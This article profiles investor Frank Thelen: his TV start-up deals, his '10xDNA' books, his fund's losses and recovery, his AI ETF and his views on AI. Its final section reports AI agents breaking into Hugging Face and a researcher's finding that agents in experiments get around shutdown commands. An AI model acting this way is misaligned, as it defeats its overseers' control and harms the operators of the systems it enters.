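Von Floerke filed for insolvency in October 2019. Schirrmacher said that more than 90 per cent of creditors had been ready to accept a rescue plan but that not all would agree. In its list, Freigeist says of the affair only that the company "did not make it".

The dispute shows how little control a minority investor may have. Due diligence can uncover a debt or a doubtful patent, but not a founder's move from suits to caviar two or three years later. An investor can negotiate a right to veto such a change, but Brutkasten does not say whether Thelen had one.

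### Consumer products and a technology investor

Henke argues that the show gives a false picture of start-ups. Her examples include a nose hair remover, cat furniture and snacks for people to share with their dogs. According to the German Startup Monitor, a survey of almost 2,000 companies, start-ups earn about 71.5 per cent of their revenue from business customers, and two thirds have a digital business model. Henke also cites the credit agency Creditsafe, which put the risk of insolvency within a year at 2.5 per cent for start-ups with a deal from the show and 1.25 per cent for all German companies. That comparison is weak because young companies generally fail more often than old ones.

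Freigeist says it had to accept after the first season that deep tech, meaning products based on new science or engineering, was "not the best fit for a prime-time TV show". None of the 11 companies on Freigeist's list is in deep tech. This mismatch matters more for Thelen than for an investor on the show such as Dümmel, who sells consumer goods.

Freigeist replies that it made an exception for the show and then learned to do food well. It supported the founders with supermarket contacts, practical help and software from Xentral, another company in its portfolio. It says that Thelen joined to help German start-ups grow, not to earn outstanding returns, but that the food companies produced them anyway and paid for bolder technology investments. Freigeist says it invested more than 3 million euros in food but does not publish its returns. The sales of yfood and Ankerkraut make a good return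 plausible, but the description "outstanding" comes from Freigeist itself.

Television suits food companies because viewers who like a soup can order it the same evening, so the broadcast itself brings in customers. A satellite maker gains very little from it. The show also made Thelen better known, which helped sell his books, and introduced him to food founders he probably would not have met otherwise. He found his main technology investments, such as Lilium and RobCo, outside the show.

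### Departure and return

Thelen withdrew from the show gradually. *Alle Startups, in die Ur-Löwe Frank Thelen bei #DHDL tatsächlich investiert hat*, an article on the news site deutsche-startups.de, reported that he wanted fewer filming days in 2019. That November he announced he would leave after the 2020 season to concentrate on his technology investments. His reason is consistent with the critics' view of the show, at least for his own work.

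He came back as a guest on 23 September 2024 for the tenth-anniversary episode, together with Jochen Schweizer, another former lion. His permanent return was announced in November 2024, and he has been a regular again since 25 August 2025. *Es ist offiziell* (2025), a notice from his press office, places his return six years after his exit, which is correct only when counting from the 2019 announcement of that exit. The new season introduced "battle pitches", in which two teams compete directly with one minute each.

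Two weeks later his press office reported the show's best ratings in more than three years. According to *„Höhle der Löwen" holt höchsten Marktanteil seit drei Jahren* (2025), which summarises a report by the media news site DWDL, 1.47 million people watched, and the show had a 15.5 per cent share of viewers aged 14 to 49. The notice credits Thelen's return with giving the programme new momentum. He may have helped, but his return alone does not explain the gain of 200,000 viewers over the previous week, when he was also on the panel.

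The 20th season began on 7 September 2026 with eight lions, the largest panel so far. Nemitz (2026), in *"Die Höhle der Löwen" Season*, expected more competition for the best start-ups and more new technology, including a window-cleaning drone, but noted that investors and founders still criticise the show. Thelen's stake in the toothbrush company Zahnheld gave him a conflict of interest in one pitch, so he dropped out before the founder, influencer Diana zur Löwen, began speaking.

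Thelen is still blunt with founders. Meissner (2026) reports in *Frank Thelen platzt nach Schaum-Pitch* that after a pitch for a bath foam product in September, Thelen told the founder he had seen very bad founders before but that this one topped them all. He had defended his bluntness in an interview with the magazine Gala that February. In his press office's summary, *Frank Thelen in der „Höhle der Löwen"* (2026), he says that nothing on the show is scripted and that founders who do not know their numbers have no chance outside the studio either.

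## The 10x idea in Thelen's books, funds and views on AI

Thelen published his first book, the autobiography "Startup-DNA", in 2018, while he was a regular on "Die Höhle der Löwen". Its subtitle translates as "Fall down, get up, change the world". The book is the source of much of what is known about his early companies, and it spent several weeks on the bestseller list. His second book, "10xDNA", written with Markus Schorn, is about the future of technology. It came out on 18 May 2020 and reached number four on the Spiegel list within two weeks. Thelen later named a fund company after it.

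### The argument of "10xDNA"

Thelen wants founders to aim from the start to make a product ten times better, which usually means dropping the existing design and building on a new technology. A company that improves its product by 5 per cent a year would need 47 years to get that far. He did not invent this idea. Astro Teller, who runs Google's research lab X, was already arguing in 2013 that a tenfold improvement can be easier than one of 10 per cent.

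Thelen then argues that several technologies are becoming good enough for such leaps at about the same time. The book discusses AI and quantum computing, among others. TEQ Capital's *Kurzvorstellung* (2025), a presentation by Thelen's fund company, gives a longer list of core technologies for the coming decades: AI, blockchain (the shared database behind Bitcoin), robotics, 3D printing, fast mobile networks, connected devices, synthetic biology, commercial space flight and energy.

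These technologies are supposed to reinforce each other. 10xDNA's earlier presentation *Technologiejahr 2024* (2024) describes them as an orchestra of revolutionary tools that will change the world more deeply than people can imagine. A delivery robot, for example, needs AI to find its way, a mobile network to report its position and a battery that lasts the day. If four technologies each independently make a product 1.8 times better, their effects multiply and the product becomes about 10.5 times better.

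Thelen thinks Germany and its neighbours will fall behind America and China unless their founders learn to think in tenfold improvements. He also wants governments to make it easier to build new technologies, so that more European start-ups can grow large.

Combining new technologies also increases the founder's risk. If a product needs four of them and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of being ready in time, the chance that all four will be ready is only about 24 per cent. Lilium, Freigeist's boldest attempt at a 10x product, ran out of money before it could finish its aircraft.

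New technologies can also harm each other. According to *Press & articles*, a list on Thelen's website, he sold his Bitcoin in 2026 mainly because of the risk from quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the secret key that protects a Bitcoin owner's coins. Thelen had promoted both technologies but now turned his attention to AI.

### A fund for 10x companies

In 2021 Thelen founded 10xDNA Capital Partners to apply the 10x idea to listed shares. Its first fund, 10xDNA – Disruptive Technologies, started on 1 September 2021. The managers chose the fund's shares instead of following an index, and private investors could buy its R share class. According to *DHDL-Investor Frank Thelen* (Voss, 2026), Thelen held out the prospect at the launch of tripling investors' money in four to eight years. That requires a return of about 32 per cent a year over four years or about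 15 per cent a year over eight.

The timing was poor because technology shares peaked that November and central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022. Higher rates hurt young technology companies most because investors value them for profits they may earn many years later. At an interest rate of 1 per cent, 100 euros due in ten years are worth about 91 euros today, but at 5 per cent they are worth about 61 euros.

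The fund had also borrowed part of its method from venture capital, according to its annual report, 10xDNA's *Jahresbericht zum 31. Dezember 2023*. That method is riskier with listed shares because a listed company may already be worth billions. The huge gains that make up for a seed investor's failures are therefore much rarer, while a failure costs just as much. In 2023 the bus maker Proterra, the 3D printer maker Velo3D and the medical scanner company Hyperfine were among the fund's worst holdings.

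Palantir, an American data analysis company, was one of the fund's best picks and a real 10x share, but the fund sold most of its holding too early and missed most of the gain. According to the annual report, it cut its holding from about 571,000 shares to 130,000 during 2023. The price was 17.17 dollars at the end of that year and roughly ten times as high two years later, when the fund no longer held any. At the later price, the original 571,000 shares would have been worth more than the whole fund. EU rules would have forced some sales anyway, since such a fund may not put more than 10 per cent of its assets into one company.

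### What became of 10,000 euros

The R class had lost 39.8 per cent since launch by the end of 2023, even though it gained 33.3 per cent that year. An investor who put in 10,000 euros at launch therefore had about 4,500 left at the end of 2022 and needed a gain of more than 120 per cent to break even. The fund was probably close to its lowest point then, because it never fell below its January level during 2023.

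The table compares this investment with the MSCI World, an index of more than 1,000 companies from developed countries. The index figures are approximate, in euros and with dividends reinvested.

| Date | Thelen's fund, R class | MSCI World |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2021 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| End of 2022 | €4,500 | €9,400 |
| End of 2023 | €6,000 | €11,200 |
| End of 2025 | €8,200 | €15,100 |
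| Summer 2026 | €10,500 | €17,500 |

The figure for the end of 2025 uses the R class price of 20.26 euros in TEQ's *Jahresbericht zum 31.12.2025* and leaves out any payouts during 2024. The last figure for the fund is an estimate based on its price in June 2023 and its return since then. In June 2023 the fund stood at a little over 60 per cent of its launch price, judging by a dollar share class that started that month. easybank's *TEQ*, a data sheet from an Austrian bank, gives a return of 18.67 per cent a year for the three years to 19 June 2026, or about 67 per cent in total. The last index figure is for mid-August.

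By mid-2026 the fund had gained nearly 36 per cent in a year and was above its issue price for the first time since the slump. But an investor in the world index would have earned about 7,000 euros more and never come close to losing half the money. The fund's sales charge of up to 5 per cent makes the comparison worse, since an investor who paid all of it had only just broken even after almost five years.

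The launch forecast is now hard to meet. Its shorter period ended in September 2025, and investors had still not recovered their money. To triple the issue price by September 2029, the fund would have to gain nearly 40 per cent a year from June 2026.

Many investors did not stay for the recovery. The number of R shares fell by 40 per cent, from 3.94 million at the end of 2023 to 2.36 million two years later. People who sold in that period took a loss and missed any later gains. Thelen's team bore at least some of the losses too, since 10xDNA said in January 2024 that its members' own investments in the funds totalled 10 million euros.

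A separate fund with a similar name and a minimum investment of 10 million euros did much better, gaining 51 per cent from launch to May 2026, according to Fonds professionell's *TEQ*. At worst, that fund was down almost 65 per cent from its peak.

### From 10xDNA to TEQ Capital

The fund company took the name TEQ Capital, short for "Technology Equity", in July 2024. The fund became TEQ – Disruptive Technologies in May 2025, and that September it absorbed a sister fund that had held no cryptocurrencies. Voss writes that the fund's price has clearly risen since the merger and renaming, but the recovery began with the 33 per cent gain in 2023.

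A change in method is a better explanation than the new name. Thelen and his co-manager Marcel Vogler discussed the bad start with the financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung. Thelen's press office summarises the discussion in *Wir haben die harte Realität der Börse kennengelernt* ("We got to know the harsh reality of the stock market"). The two managers hired experienced investment specialists and replaced bets on early-stage companies with discounted cash flow analysis, which estimates what a company's future cash earnings are worth today. One of the new advisers, Gunnar Miller, had been global director of research at Allianz Global Investors.

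The effect of the new method is difficult to separate from the general rise in technology shares. In 2023 the fund beat the S&P 500, which gained about 25 per cent, but not the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100, which gained 55 per cent. In 2025 the R class rose by 7 per cent, about as much as the MSCI World in euros.

The company's forecasts for 2024 allow another check. In January of that year 10xDNA expected the lead of the seven largest American technology companies to shrink in favour of smaller ones. The seven pulled further ahead instead, and the fund's own report for 2025 describes a historically high concentration in the main American indices. The same presentation did better with individual companies. It highlighted three shares:

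- Alphawave, a British designer of chips for fast data connections, cost 1.29 pounds at the end of 2023. Qualcomm later bought the company for about 1.83 pounds a share.
- The American health insurer Oscar Health rose from 9.15 to 14.51 dollars by the end of 2025.
- Aehr Test Systems, which makes machines for testing chips, fell in 2024 and was no longer in the fund at the end of 2025.

Two good picks out of three is a respectable result, but the sample is too small to show skill. TEQ's later marketing is even less useful for judging skill, because the 2025 presentation lists four more companies from a second fund that found buyers, with gains of 50 to 110 per cent, but no losing investments for comparison.

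A few shares now have a large influence on the fund. In June 2026 Oscar Health, the memory chip maker Micron and Compass Pathways each made up about 9 per cent of it. Compass Pathways develops psychedelic treatments, and its share price jumped in spring 2026 after an American executive order to speed up regulation of such therapies. Compass Pathways was a good investment for TEQ, but it had little to do with the technologies on TEQ's list.

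### The AI ETF

TEQ's first ETF, the TEQ – General Artificial Intelligence ETF, has been on the stock exchange since early January 2026. It contains about 90 companies and costs 0.69 per cent a year, according to Finanzfluss, a German financial information site. *Frank Thelen startet ersten ETF* (2026), a notice from his press office, describes it as a passive product mainly for private investors. "Passive" means that the ETF follows an index and nobody picks shares from day to day. But TEQ developed this index specially, with the Cologne firm NaroIQ, so buyers still depend on TEQ's judgement about which companies will profit from AI.

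Thelen seeded the ETF with one million euros of his own money. In January, Finanzfluss listed its total volume at less than one million. If both figures are right, early losses had slightly reduced his stake and almost nobody else had invested yet.

By mid-August 2026 the ETF had gained about 34 per cent since its stock market launch, against 16 per cent for an ETF on the MSCI World. Both figures come from an article in the business magazine Capital. Thelen's press office summarised the article under the headline *KI-ETF von Frank Thelen* (2026) and added that Thelen "beats the MSCI World". Capital seems to have had a different emphasis, because the web address of its article contains the German words for "hardly any inflows from investors". The summary mentions only in its last sentence that there was no great rush of customers.

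Investors have reasons to be cautious. Eight months is a short period, and AI shares were rising strongly. Werther (2026) reports in *Achtung* that only 29 per cent of thematic ETFs beat the MSCI World. Thelen's earlier fund may also have made people wary.

TEQ as a whole is growing again. It reported more than 100 million euros under management in June 2026 (*TEQ Capital wieder über der Marke von 100 Millionen Euro*, 2026). In the autumn it reported more than 110 million, over a third of it from professional investors. Part of that growth came from rising share prices.

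### Regulation, robots and office work

Thelen has also tried to influence policy directly. Between 2018 and 2021, he and Dorothee Bär, the minister of state responsible for digital policy, jointly headed the federal Innovation Council, which advised the government on digitalisation. It met only twice a year, so it could change little. In June 2021, he was one of ten start-up entrepreneurs who together gave 500,000 euros to the Free Democrats, a pro-business party.

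His criticism of Europe has become sharper since the book. At a congress in Zurich in April 2026, he said that the continent was regulating itself "zu Tode" (to death) and thinking too small, while China and the United States moved ahead with concrete plans. *Die nächsten fünf Jahre werden verrückter, als wir denken* (2026), his press office's summary of the speech, gives no examples of rules he would abolish, so it does not show what he thinks of the EU's AI Act. Some European regulation helps his own business, because his ETF is a UCITS, a type of fund that a company can offer throughout the EU once one member state has authorised it.

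In Zurich he also predicted that humanoid robots would become "the biggest product in the world" and said that several companies were close to mass production. In February he had gone further, saying that humanoid robots were already fully developed and that only production still had to grow, according to *Podcast „ungeskriptet"* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his own portfolio, since RobCo's Alfie is not due until March 2027.

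In the same podcast, Thelen said that AI could already take over most traditional office work. In the autumn, he described on LinkedIn how an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, prepares him for pitch meetings by analysing the start-up, checking its numbers and drafting three critical questions. The post is labelled "Ad", so it is weak evidence of how well such agents work. Another question in the podcast was how people will earn a living if AI keeps improving this fast. Thelen has long supported some form of universal basic income, which would be one answer.

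### His reply to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of powerful AI. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, according to ntv's *Anthropic-Chef fordert langsameres Tempo bei KI-Entwicklung* (2026). One of Amodei's reasons was an attack that summer in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wanted outside experts to have wide access to the leading American companies, democratic countries to agree on common rules, and governments to coordinate the pace of development, with a possible halt if serious risks appeared.

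Thelen replied on LinkedIn that Altman's warnings were mainly about money. He believed Altman was preparing OpenAI's stock market listing and wanted to cut the enormous cost of training new models. He wrote that "We need to slow down" simply sounds better than "we need to save money". The post appears in his *Newsroom*.

He has a point about motives. The Science Media Center Germany, which collected researchers' reactions in Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026), *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, also notes that AI companies have an interest in publicity and in protecting themselves from the consequences of safety failures. But a warning can be true even if the company that issues it profits from it. The researchers consider the risks real, though very hard to measure, and see sensible ideas in Amodei's proposals.

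Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety at the University of Stuttgart, is also sceptical about parts of the debate. He rejects estimates such as a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as false precision and thinks a sudden takeover by AI is unlikely. He expects a series of smaller incidents in which people give up a little more control each time. He says AI agents in experiments already get around shutdown commands, and he regards the Hugging Face attack as typical of the problem. Thelen does not address this evidence when he explains Altman's motives.

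Thelen has a financial interest of his own. He sells an ETF built on the expectation that AI will keep advancing. His press office's *General AI von morgen* (2026) presents the fund alongside his belief that general AI, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, is humanity's greatest invention. A coordinated slowdown could hurt the chip makers and data centre companies that such a fund depends on. This doesn't make Thelen wrong about Altman, but it is a reason to treat Thelen's motives with the same suspicion.

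### Roles in December 2026

Thelen runs two investment businesses from Bonn. He finances start-ups at Freigeist Capital with Marc Sieberger and Alex Koch, and in spring 2026 the firm put more money into the biotechnology company BioThrust. He is also chief executive of TEQ Capital, where Sieberger and Koch are also on the team. Besides Disruptive Technologies and the ETF, TEQ offers a fund for small and medium-sized technology companies, launched in February 2023, and a clean technology fund, launched in March 2024.

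He is also lead investor in the Tell's Arrow Opportunities Bond Fund, which he launched in December 2023 with the Geneva firm Genève Invest. The fund buys corporate bonds, including some that look unusually cheap, rather than investing in 10x technology. It had gained about 32 per cent by the end of 2025.

His media work supports these businesses. He is a regular investor on "Die Höhle der Löwen", appears on talk shows, and publishes news about his investments through his own press office and on LinkedIn, where some of his posts are paid advertising.
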